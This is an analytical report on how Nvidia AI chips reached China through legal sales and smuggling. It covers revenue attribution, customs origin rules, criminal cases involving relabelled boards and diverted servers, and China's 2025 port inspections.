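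The location of a customer's headquarters also doesn't show where the chips end up. Many of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers, and sales to a Taiwanese firm that builds servers for Alibaba count under Taiwan. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the US and Europe. It did not say how much of the other 24% was for China.

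| Figure | Amount | What it covers | Period | What links it to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported orders | At least $16 billion | H20s ordered, delivered or not | January to March 2025 | The buyers are Chinese companies |
| Nvidia's H20 sales | $4.6 billion | H20s sold | 27 January to 9 April 2025 | Nvidia designed the chip mainly for China |
| Nvidia's China revenue, old method | $17.1 billion | All products | Year to 26 January 2025 | Billing address |
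| Nvidia's China revenue, new method | $25.0 billion | All products | Year to 26 January 2025 | Customer's headquarters |
| Epoch AI's import total | Almost $18 billion | H20s only | 2024 launch to April 2025 | Estimated arrival in China |

Epoch AI's total is close to the $17.11 billion by chance and does not confirm it. The total includes $4.6 billion of H20s sold after fiscal 2025 ended, which leaves about $13.4 billion for that year. This is 78% of Nvidia's China revenue by the old method and 54% by the new one. The higher share is possible, since H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025 equalled 83% of the revenue billed to China. Epoch AI converts its total to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which implies some 1.5 million H20s at roughly $12,000 each. Although it describes these chips as imported, the figure is probably another estimate from Nvidia's revenue, not a count at the border.

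### What the published trade statistics showed

*China-US chip trade amid Nvidia's Trump deal*, an article by the economic data company CEIC, examines Chinese import data for the effect of US controls. It appeared after Washington's 15% plan became public in August 2025. CEIC found that the US share of China's chip imports fell from 10–12% in 2017 to about 4% in 2023, then recovered to about 10% in early 2025. The average price of a chip from the US rose from less than $1 in 2017 and 2018 to nearly $4. CEIC took the price rise as a sign that China was buying more expensive US chips, such as AI accelerators and advanced processors, and noted that a few chips costing tens of thousands of dollars can raise the average substantially.

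H20 sales were large enough to have affected the average price of US chips imported by China. China's chip imports averaged about $96 billion a quarter in 2024. At that pace, a 10% US share is $9.6 billion a quarter, or about 2.4 billion chips at $4 each. If every H20 had entered as a US chip, Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales could explain almost half the value of China's US chip imports in early 2025, or about $1.90 of the average price.

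Very few H20s can have raised CEIC's average. CEIC's series covers only the tariff category for bare chips, which excludes H20s on boards and in servers. Nvidia's large Chinese customers use complete servers, which server makers build from boards that already carry the chips. An H20 could therefore have raised the average only if it arrived as a bare chip and its importer declared it as American, although TSMC made it in Taiwan.

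The recovery in the US share must have another explanation. Imports of other processors could have raised the share without any H20s, since CEIC mentions advanced processors as well as accelerators, and Intel makes many of its processors in the US. Stockpiling could have had the same effect. Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese firms had rushed to buy chips in 2024 ahead of tighter US sanctions.

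### The April 2025 notice on where a chip comes from

Importers had been declaring some Taiwan-made chips as American, which became expensive in April 2025, when China imposed retaliatory tariffs on US goods. On 11 April, the day Beijing announced an increase from 84% to 125%, the China Semiconductor Industry Association sent its members an urgent notice advising them to declare the location of the wafer fabrication plant as the origin of every integrated circuit, whether packaged or not. SMM's *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025) lists the regulations behind this advice. A good made in more than one country originates where it was last substantially transformed, which customs judges mainly by a change in the tariff code. For chips, the first four digits must change. Turning a silicon wafer into circuits changes them, but packaging the finished circuit does not.

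The better-supported account is that this rule was old and importers had applied it loosely. An unnamed source at the association said so in SMM's *The "Place of Tape-Out as Origin" Rule for Semiconductors Clarified Again* (2025), and a named analyst at the research firm Sigmaintell agreed that the standard had not changed. Industry insiders told SMM that companies had declared origin by the place of design, fabrication or packaging, and one distributor told TMTPost that importers had often copied it from the product label. TMTPost's *China Introduces New Rules on Chip Origin Certification* (2025) nevertheless treated the rule as new, as did Chen's *Chip war*, at least in its headline.

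The notice was good news for Nvidia's customers. Reuters' *US chipmakers outsourcing manufacturing will escape China's tariffs* cites EETop, a Chinese chip industry forum, which explained that customs would treat chips as Taiwanese if TSMC made them for US designers such as AMD and Qualcomm. The same reasoning applies to the H20, which TSMC also makes. Chips that Intel and Texas Instruments make in the US would face the full tariff.

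The notice makes the US share hard to compare before and after April 2025. If an importer had been declaring a Californian company's chips as American because of the label, following the notice would have moved its imports to Taiwan in the statistics, although the chips still came from the same factory. The tariff would also have discouraged purchases of chips that really were made in the US. Either effect would reduce the US share, and both began within days of the H20 licence requirement, so a fall in the share that spring could easily have been attributed to US export controls instead. CEIC's account of the share stops in early 2025, so it cannot be used to measure the change.

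The notice does not cover boards and servers, which follow the general rule. Mounting a chip on a board changes its four-digit code from 8542 to 8473, and building the board into a server changes the code to 8471. If customs uses the same test for these goods, their origin is the place of assembly. A Taiwanese H20 on a board from a factory in Vietnam would then count as a Vietnamese computer part. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* describes a similar gap in the trade in chipmaking machines. The three largest US toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025. Chinese customs data by origin imply a far lower figure, because the companies now build many of their machines in Southeast Asia.

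An outsider is more likely to find signs of H20 purchases in China's imports of computers and computer parts from Taiwan and other assembly locations than in its imports of US chips. A rise in those imports in the first months of 2025 and a fall after April would be consistent with Nvidia's account, though Chinese buyers import many other computers from the same places. An official able to search the declaration records by model would find the honestly declared boards regardless of the origin the importer listed.

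## Smuggled chips: relabelled goods, intermediaries and the routes through Hong Kong

A search of Chinese customs declarations for Nvidia model names finds only the accelerators whose importers declared the true model. Buyers of the A800, H800 and H20 had little reason to lie about it. Traders in smuggled chips, which reach mainland China in breach of US export controls, have lied on many documents, some of which prosecutors in the US and Taiwan have collected. But they told most of the known lies to the exporting country or the manufacturer. A trader who labels an H200 as an adapter when exporting it from New York can still declare it accurately in Shenzhen, where lacking a US licence is not an offence.

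Most of what these traders told Chinese customs has to be inferred, because prosecutors could make their case without Chinese customs forms. They had to show that the goods left, or were about to leave, on false papers or without a licence.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the "Sandkyan" labels

Operation Gatekeeper is a US investigation into exports of Nvidia chips through a network of small companies and warehouses. Alan Hao Hsu, an exporter from Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. That figure includes attempts, so it is not a total for what reached China. More than $50 million in funding for the scheme was wired from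 China. Hsu's sentencing was due on 18 February 2026.

Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. Both were in custody in December 2025, and neither had been convicted. The relabelling, the best-known part of the story, is an allegation from the charges against these two men.

*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) gives the fullest account of the relabelling. The affidavit against Yuan by Tyler Fox, a US Commerce Department agent, describes a visit to a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, where an undercover agent watched two men stick preprinted labels over the product codes on Nvidia boards. The labels carried the brand name "SANDKYAN", and Fox could find no sign that such a company existed. New labels on the outside of the boxes described the contents as "Adapter Group", made in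 Taiwan, with new product numbers, serial numbers and QR codes. One of the men told the agent that the change was for "export purposes".

Similar goods went by several names in the paperwork.

| Document | Name of the goods | Stated destination |
|---|---|---|
| US export filings, March to May 2025 | Adapter group, adapter module or adapter board | An air freight facility near Toronto |
| Invoice and shipping instructions, March 2025 | 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" | A logistics company in Hong Kong |
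| Labels and packing slip for 85 A100s, 3 June 2025 | Contactor controllers | A company in Germany |
| New papers for the same 85 A100s, 6 June 2025 | "PCIE Modules" and "Contactors Controller" | A company in Taipei |

The filings for Toronto claimed that the goods needed no licence and left the export-control classification blank. The name and destination given for the 85 A100s both changed within three days, after US agents had visited the warehouse holding them. "PCIE Modules" was the most accurate label, since many accelerators plug into a computer's PCIe slots, but these A100s mount on a special baseboard instead.

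Fox described no Chinese import declaration for any of these goods. The Hong Kong company due to receive the 23 "adapter groups" was affiliated with a Shenzhen firm that supplied AI equipment and handled import and export declarations. The same group could have bought the boards, received them in Hong Kong and prepared the mainland import declaration. It would also have had the information to write an accurate one. When the network believed that a thief had taken its New Jersey stock, it sent six people to check the boxes before paying $1 million for their return. They carried a list in English and Mandarin that began with "91 H200 GPU baseboards", and photographs of the boards with their false labels.

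If the importer instead kept the false name, a port inspection might have missed it, because the box, the board and the declaration would all have carried the same invented brand. An officer would have had to recognise the board, peel back a sticker or question the price. At roughly $30,000 a chip, an eight-chip H200 baseboard costs about $240,000, far more than an adapter would normally cost.

The declared price is probably the best clue to a relabelled accelerator. Declaring 23 such boards at the price of ordinary adapters would evade around $700,000 (RMB 5 million) of VAT, far above the threshold for a criminal case. Declaring a false name with the true price risks only a small fine, so a careful trader hiding the model would have good reason to declare the true price. An analyst at the General Administration of Customs could therefore search for computer parts with very high unit prices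 and find accelerators that a search for "Nvidia" had missed.

Even with an accurate list of models, the chips would be hard to count. The goods that US agents detained in New Jersey included 91 H200 baseboards and 20 A100 baseboards, each with room for eight chips. A customs form could record these as 111 pieces, although they carried 888 accelerators. Inspectors listed 14 loose H200 cards in the same warehouse, a later document from the network mentioned 100, and the US agents recorded 14 boxes of ten, which is ten times the inspectors' count.

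The supporting documents are less trustworthy than the boxes. After the seizure, members of the network allegedly discussed which company to name as the buyer and planned to fill in the contracts, purchase orders and invoices once they had decided. The documents were meant for US investigators, but Chinese customs relies on the same kinds of document. A customs agent who compared them would find no discrepancies if one person had written them all together. Yuan worried that the dates would expose the story as false, which suggests that old transport records are harder to fake than contracts.

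An estimate of China's holdings should exclude the New Jersey goods, worth about $30.3 million, because they never left the US. The same is true of the 85 A100s, worth about $663,000. Other purchases did reach China. According to Fox, shipping records for a Houston company whose description matches Hao Global show chips moving through Singapore and Malaysia to China.

### The Supermicro servers

The charges against three people associated with Supermicro, a US server maker, involve far more hardware. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, that prosecutors announced the charges in March 2026 and that the defendants include a co-founder of the company. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which also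 draws on Reuters.

In the indictment, $2.5 billion is the value of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia, and prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million of servers reached China. Press reports usually describe the case as a $2.5 billion diversion to China. More than $510 million of servers may have gone there, but the smaller figure is safer for estimating imports. At the $316,000 that Taiwan News gave for a comparable Supermicro server, $510 million would buy about 1,600 servers, or nearly 13,000 accelerators at eight to a server. The full $2.5 billion would buy about 63,000 accelerators. Both accelerator counts are rough because the servers in the US case were not all the same model.

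One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods from the US. His plea does not prove the case against anyone else. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reported that Liaw's trial had moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Patel's article is the only source for that date, and it survives as a repost on an internet forum.

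The deception was mainly about where the servers were. On paper, the Southeast Asian company was the customer. According to Patel, surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and another man using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, which they then put on dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. If that is right, an inspector relying on the stickers would have concluded that the servers were in Southeast Asia while they were running in China. A Chinese inspector looking at the real server might have found no sticker. The chips also store serial numbers electronically, which removing the stickers doesn't change, but an inspector would have to switch the machine on to read them.

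Chinese customs declarations have no field for serial numbers, so an importer could have filed an accurate declaration despite the missing stickers, naming the maker, server model and configuration. A search for "Nvidia" might still have missed it, because Supermicro made the servers and the accelerators would appear only in the configuration, if the importer listed them. An analyst would need a list of server models and the number of chips in each.

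The $510 million of servers probably left some record in China, because the 13% VAT on them would have come to about $66 million. Either Chinese customs collected roughly that amount and holds declarations for the machines, perhaps under false names, or the importers evaded enough tax to commit a serious crime under Chinese law. It is unclear from press accounts of the US case which happened. Servers that went to large companies are more likely to have been declared and taxed, because those companies can reclaim the VAT.

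### The Keelung case and its three routes

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, have published the most precise account of how a batch of servers travelled. On 24 August 2026 they indicted managers from the Taiwan offices of Nvidia and Supermicro, along with several local businessmen, over an order for 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that a local company, Flying Tiger Technology, first received 2 servers and then 64, and that all 66 went on to Chinese buyers. The company then received or was due to receive another 64, of which 8 reached China and the authorities seized 56. At eight chips per server, the 74 servers that reached China hold 592 accelerators.

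Headlines differ on the number of defendants because there were two sets of charges. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that eight people face charges of breach of trust and document forgery over the exports, and a ninth faces charges in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. Flying Tiger's actual head, who was still wanted in August, is not among the nine. 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, reported for Taiwan's Central News Agency that two defendants had admitted the siphoning and that prosecutors recommended lighter sentences for them. The Nvidia manager was not one of the two, and prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years in that case.

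Nvidia and Supermicro sold these servers only to approved buyers, banned resale and required a site visit for orders of more than eight. According to prosecutors, the defendants' first false statement was to tell the two manufacturers that the machines would stay in Taiwan (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). The supposed site was a data centre that lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. The Nvidia manager allegedly emailed his superiors that he had completed the checks.

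Early in the investigation, Taiwan News reported that three suspects had also given false information on Taiwanese customs declarations to play down the technology in the servers. One of the people later indicted ran a customs clearance firm, so the alleged forgery involved someone whose trade is supposed to check such papers. 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026), from a Taiwanese broadcaster, also describes forged customs documents. These accounts all concern exports from Taiwan and, as in the US cases, there is no public copy of what the Chinese buyers declared.

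Only 8 of the 74 servers went through Hong Kong, and they went to Japan first. Another 50 went through Indonesia and 16 went straight to China, according to the Associated Press report *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (ABC News, 2026). Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan to handle the 8 servers sent there.

The route affects how likely a false product name is to be repeated in China. On a direct shipment, the carrier that collects the goods in Taiwan also supplies the manifest to Chinese customs. If the exporter had declared the 16 directly shipped servers as ordinary ones in Taiwan, the importer would have been safer doing the same in China, to match the manifest. With a stop in Indonesia or Hong Kong, the traders could end one transport contract, begin another and write new papers, which might be more or less accurate than the old ones.

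Falsifying a shipment's origin also affects the published trade statistics, which list imports by place of origin. 三立新聞網's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* (2026) describes the forged export papers as a way of "laundering" the servers' origin. If the Chinese declarations repeated a false origin, the 50 servers that went through Indonesia might appear in the statistics as computers from Indonesia rather than from the place where Supermicro built them.

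Flying Tiger's head allegedly made more than $21.2 million on the 74 servers, or about $287,000 each. Focus Taiwan calls this sum illicit proceeds and 王 calls it profit. Profit makes more sense, because otherwise the company would have sold scarce servers for less than their ordinary market value of $316,000. A Chinese buyer would then have paid about $600,000 for each machine, which is roughly the price an honest customs declaration would have shown. The importer could have used one old, genuine invoice to declare the Taiwanese price instead. That would have saved about $37,000 in VAT per server, or roughly RMB 260,000, which is above the threshold for a criminal case against a company.

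By mid-November 2026 the Keelung case had produced charges and no reported verdicts.

### What happens to the papers in Hong Kong

Hong Kong matters more in the Gatekeeper case, where the network had its own logistics company there. The bill of lading for the 23 "adapter groups" of March 2025 named that company as the final recipient, so the carrier's delivery ended in Hong Kong. The exemption for cargo in transit would therefore not have applied, and the shipment should have needed an import declaration to Hong Kong customs, presumably with the name on the invoice, "Sandkyan Adapter Group".

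The Hong Kong company could then resell the boards to a mainland importer, issue a new invoice and packing list, and hire a truck to Shenzhen. The truck's manifest would start in Hong Kong. Mainland customs would receive documents only for the last few dozen kilometres, with no US export filing and no record of Toronto. The importer would still have to state where the goods were made, but "Taiwan" would raise no suspicion because it would match the false labels and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there.

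Nobody has published the next document in this chain, and Fox did not claim that these 23 pieces crossed into the mainland. Agents inferred that they were Nvidia accelerators from the matching descriptions on other shipments in the case. If they did cross, one batch of boards could have three records: a false one in the US, a false one in Hong Kong and a mainland one of unknown accuracy. If officers obtained import declarations from Hong Kong customs, they could compare them with the mainland ones by date, weight and number of pieces, and investigate any box that left Hong Kong under a different name from the one it arrived with. This would not find a board driven across the border without a declaration.

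Splitting the journey this way also protects the final buyers. A mainland buyer who receives an H200 board from a Hong Kong seller, accurately described and properly invoiced, may know nothing about a warehouse in New Jersey.

### What C4ADS found in trade records

Some traders do not use false names. In September, C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks through public records, published an analysis of Chinese government records, Asian trade data and company filings. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of a single eight-chip server.

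C4ADS counted only chips that the documents and trade data named explicitly, so every shipment on its list can be recognised as a restricted Nvidia product from its description alone. The list is useful evidence about smuggling routes where traders tell customs the truth. An exporter in Vietnam who names the chip openly has no obvious reason to want the Chinese importer to rename it, and the goods were already travelling with papers that gave the real model. The 50 shipments are therefore good candidates for having been declared honestly in China.

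The same method would miss "adapter groups", "contactor controllers" and any server whose description left out its accelerators, as well as shipments through countries whose records C4ADS did not have or did not search. The 50 Keelung servers that went through Indonesia were by themselves worth about $16 million at Taiwanese prices, more than everything C4ADS found on its three routes in three years. The $510 million in the Supermicro indictment is 38 times the C4ADS total. C4ADS wrote that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, and the criminal cases suggest that they do so by a wide margin.

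However, the $13.4 million should not be scaled up by a fixed factor. Large, organised networks have more to lose from an honest description than a trader with one server, so the share of shipments declared under their true names probably falls as the sums rise. The C4ADS shipments may therefore be good evidence about small traders but not about large networks.

Chinese customs could fairly easily get a first measure of how often smuggled chips enter China under their own name. The 50 export records presumably include dates, values and buyers. Officials could look for matching imports in the following weeks, either from the country of export or from Hong Kong, and count how many of the declarations named the chip. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this.

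C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, about $30,000 each, usually as one item in a much larger contract. The sellers were companies without the usual credentials. Unlike customs records, these purchase records link a named model to a named user. In a post-clearance audit, customs officers could start with the seller and ask for the import declaration, although a small reseller that bought its chips from another mainland trader would not have one.

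The largest figure in the C4ADS analysis is the $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, imported between 2022 and 2025. It is also the weakest evidence of what crossed the Chinese border. C4ADS traced owners who may have ties to China, but Chinese ownership does not show that the servers moved there from Southeast Asia. Megaspeed's imports do not belong in a count of China's accelerators without evidence that they went there.

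### The $1 billion market and Nvidia's position

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had been sold in China in three months of that year. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. At about $30,000 each, the price the universities paid, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 chips, or fewer if many were newer, more expensive models.

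The contracts make this stronger than a report based only on unnamed sources, but they record sales, so a server that three dealers sold in turn could be counted three times. The $1 billion may also include some of the servers in the Supermicro indictment, so the two figures should not be added together.

Nvidia denied for much of 2025 that there was a problem. In May, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and pointed out that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. That argument had some force for those systems but very little for the products in the criminal cases. That same month, 85 A100s were in an office in Virginia, packed in 26 boxes, and they later fitted on one pallet. After the Financial Times report, Nvidia said that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or economic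 sense, because it serviced only authorised products. The lack of service gives buyers a reason to prefer legal chips, but it does not show that they bought no smuggled ones.

After the Keelung indictments, Nvidia spokesman Patrick Rutherford said the company would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations, according to ABC News. Supermicro said its own cooperation with investigators had led to the arrests of two former employees. In November, 三立新聞網 covered a foreign press report that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese politicians for help with the case. Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about it.

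Huang changed his account on 3 December 2026, when he testified at a US Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He also told the senators that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Newsweek. Both statements can be true, because a manufacturer can follow the rules and still sell to a customer who lies. His testimony makes Nvidia's earlier denials a poor reason to doubt the court cases, but he did not say how many chips were smuggled, and Nvidia's sales records would show only the first buyer.

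## The port inspections of autumn 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, Chinese customs did little to stop chip imports as long as importers paid the taxes due at the border, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* (10 October 2025). The newspaper gave no source for this, but it fits Chinese law, which does not treat a missing US licence as an offence. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, had written in July that Chinese rules allowed firms to import restricted Nvidia chips if they cleared customs and paid tax.

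According to the article, customs had changed course and sent teams to major ports to check chip shipments. If so, officers had begun looking for goods that they would previously have taxed and released. The evidence for the change is weaker than the headlines suggest, because it comes from a handful of unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper.

### What customs acted on before 2025

The best-documented seizure of graphics hardware involved AMD gaming cards, which needed no US licence. In March 2022, officers from two Shenzhen customs offices inspected a company's shipment at Huanggang port, on the boundary with Hong Kong, and found three cards with one label stuck over another. The model names underneath did not match the declaration, so the officers had samples examined. They concluded that all 5,840 cards were different models from those declared. PC Gamer's *$3M worth of AMD graphics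 cards seized by Chinese authorities* quotes the customs statement, which valued the goods at more than RMB 20 million, or about RMB 3,400 a card.

The likely motive was to reduce tax. According to TechPowerUp's *Thousands of Mislabeled XFX Graphic Cards Worth $3.15M Seized* (2022), the stickers showed supposedly cheaper models. Tom's Hardware wrote that the cards were worth $3 million more than the importer had declared, but the customs statement gives that sum as the cards' total value and does not mention the declared value. VAT on RMB 20 million is RMB 2.6 million, so understating the value by about 8% would have evaded enough tax to pass the RMB 200,000 threshold for a criminal case.

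The false labels on the AMD cards resemble the "Sandkyan" stickers in the Gatekeeper case, so Chinese officers had already caught this trick when they opened the boxes. It is unclear how often they missed it. TweakTown, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a student who carried six Nvidia accelerators from Singapore to China in a suitcase and declared them at $100 each without raising suspicion. The 13% tax on the declared $600 is $78, but it would have been $7,800 at a price of $10,000 a card. Although customs may have cared mainly about tax, it did not always collect the full amount.

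### From the H20 summons to the September order

Pressure on Chinese buyers began soon after Washington promised H20 licences in July 2025. According to people familiar with the matter cited by Notebookcheck, a hardware news site, remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 15 July had angered senior Chinese officials. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, then worked with the state planning commission and the industry ministry to discourage H20 purchases. Within a week, the Cyberspace Administration had used "window guidance", an informal instruction issued without a published rule, to tell companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to halt new orders.

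On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and asked for an explanation and supporting evidence, according to the Xinhua report in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator's statement, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates, pointed to US lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking features. It also cited unnamed US experts who said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but it cited no test of an H20.

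Reports in August differed on how strict the guidance was. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described notices that discouraged firms from using the chip, most strongly for work related to government or national security. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, The Information reported the same day that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend all H20 purchases. Both reports could be accurate if the regulator gave the biggest buyers stricter instructions than everyone else.

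In practice, the guidance blocked H20 sales. Brookings, a US think tank, writes that Nvidia "never sold any H20 chips" because Chinese authorities told companies not to buy them, and that Nvidia stopped making the chip. The claim about sales can only refer to the period after July 2025, since Nvidia had sold billions of dollars' worth of H20s before April.

In mid-September the Cyberspace Administration turned to the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that Nvidia had designed for China and that buyers could also use for AI. The Financial Times, citing three people, reported on 17 September that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders. The first version of the article said the instruction to stop buying covered "all" Nvidia AI chips. The newspaper later removed that word, and Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia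 AI Chips* (2025) corrected its summary to match. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), which relied on its own sources, mentioned only the RTX Pro 6000D.

Yet the Financial Times wrote in October that the September order had covered "all Nvidia products", without explaining why it had returned to the broader wording. The narrower version is safer to rely on because two newsrooms reported it from their own sources. The difference matters little for the H20, which the August guidance already covered, but more for products such as gaming cards.

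The order mostly stopped purchases that companies were still planning. Bloomberg wrote that several had indicated they would buy tens of thousands of the chips. Reuters described demand as lukewarm and said some large companies had decided not to place orders.

### The October report, claim by claim

The Financial Times report makes several claims, and the number of people behind each one varies.

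| Claim | Stated source |
|---|---|
| In recent weeks, customs teams had begun strict checks on semiconductor shipments at major ports | Three people |
| The checks began as a way to make Chinese companies stop ordering the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D | The same three people |
| Customs later extended the checks to all advanced semiconductors, partly to catch smuggling | One person |
| Some officials also looked for false declarations in the past | Two people |
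| Customs coordinated the checks with the Cyberspace Administration | None |

The best-supported claims are therefore that the checks took place and that they had the first aim reported. But the Financial Times did not say whether its three sources were officials, importers or customs agents, and all three could have heard the same account from one colleague. Customs did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters said in a story carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that it could not immediately verify the report. *Beijing stops foreign chips at the border* (2025), by the Chinese policy analysis firm Trivium China, also cites the Financial Times for the inspections, so it does not count as confirmation.

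Some details changed as other outlets repeated the Financial Times story. The Financial Times described the inspections as a joint effort and did not say which agency was in charge. Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report* described the Cyberspace Administration as coordinating them with help from customs.

Reuters also described the extension more narrowly, as covering advanced chips "that breach U.S. export curbs", whereas the single source had said it covered all advanced semiconductor products. The broader version would include legal accelerators from AMD, and perhaps high-end processors and memory. It is also more practical, because a trader may have hidden a smuggled H200 under a false model name, and officers looking for one would have to open boxes that supposedly contained something else.

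The teams may also have needed the extension to find much. By October, few new H20s were likely to be on their way to China, because deliveries had stopped in April and Beijing had since discouraged new orders. Officers might still have found H20s that traders had stored in Hong Kong or bought from customers elsewhere. But a large operation at ports across the country makes more sense if officers were also looking for smuggled chips. DIGITIMES had reported in July that the trade in these was thriving. One distributor had reportedly sold several hundred servers with Nvidia's newer B200 chips for nearly $400 million.

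An honestly declared and taxed H20 was not smuggled under Chinese law unless Beijing had restricted the model, so it is unclear what officers were supposed to do with one. Customs could still open the shipment, ask for the contract and invoice, and hold the goods while it checked them. A large company might then cancel its next order to avoid the delay and the attention of its regulator. The Financial Times wrote that the aim was to stop companies from ordering the chips, and did not say that customs had confiscated or returned any.

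Neither the newspaper nor the outlets that followed it named a port, gave the number of inspections, described a seizure, said how long the operation would last or cited a published order. After the AMD seizure in 2022, by contrast, customs posted the number of cards, their value, the port and pictures on social media.

Chinese authorities published other trade measures that month. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025), a weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen government agency, lists new export controls on rare earths and port fees on US ships among the highlights of its 13 October issue, but no order on chip imports. If customs acted on an internal instruction, as seems likely, importers had no published text to tell them which models would cause problems at customs.

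### Why Beijing might have ordered the checks

The most directly supported explanation for the inspections is that they were meant to enforce the guidance. All three of the newspaper's sources gave this as the original aim. The Cyberspace Administration could tell ByteDance to cancel an order, but it had no officers at the ports. Customs could see whether the chips kept arriving and could use the declarations to identify companies that had ignored the instruction.

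Security, Beijing's official reason for wanting the purchases to stop, explains the inspections poorly, because an officer can't detect a backdoor in a chip by opening a box and reading a label.

Protecting Chinese chipmakers is a better explanation. The Financial Times reported that senior officials had concluded domestic chips were now comparable to the versions Nvidia made for China, and that China aimed to triple its output of advanced semiconductors in 2026. Techzine's *China bans big tech companies from buying Nvidia chips* gives the same explanation for the September order. The first targets, the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, also fit this explanation because they were the legal products most likely to take orders from Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

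Engineering staff at Chinese companies told Reuters that Nvidia's chips performed better than domestic ones. Tom's Hardware also pointed to shortages of memory and factory capacity in China. Both points suggest that the policy would hurt Chinese AI companies, but they aren't evidence against the motive being to protect domestic chipmakers, because Beijing would have had less need to stop buyers from choosing Nvidia if they had preferred domestic chips.

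The argument that China used the port checks to bargain with Washington depends mostly on timing. US and Chinese negotiators met in Madrid on 14 and 15 September. The Shenzhen bulletin for the following week reports both those talks and a further Chinese antitrust investigation of Nvidia. The order on the RTX Pro 6000D came just after the talks. The report on the port checks appeared at about the same time as the rare-earth controls, and a later issue of the bulletin reports that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Busan on 30 October. Jensen Huang seemed to see a connection in September, when he said that the two governments "have larger agendas to work out", according to Reuters' *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases* (2025).

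Events after the Busan meeting weaken this explanation. The bulletin's 17 November issue reports that by mid-November China had suspended the port fees and the rare-earth controls and resumed imports of US logs and soybeans. Its list of concessions does not include chips, but this proves little, because an unpublished measure would probably not have been listed even if Beijing had dropped it. However, Beijing imposed new restrictions on Nvidia chips in 2026, which it had little reason to do if the port checks had only been a way to gain leverage before Busan. It may still have been using chips in a longer negotiation, which HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports* suggests as a possible reason for the stop on H200 imports in January.

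Beijing may also have wanted to know who was buying Nvidia chips and why. In August the Cyberspace Administration had summoned Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and several smaller companies to justify their H20 purchases, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Questions Tencent, ByteDance on Buying NVIDIA H20* (2025). The reported review of old declarations also fits this explanation, since it could not stop chips that had already arrived. But none of the newspaper's sources said that gathering information was an aim, and officials enforcing the guidance would have asked many of the same questions.

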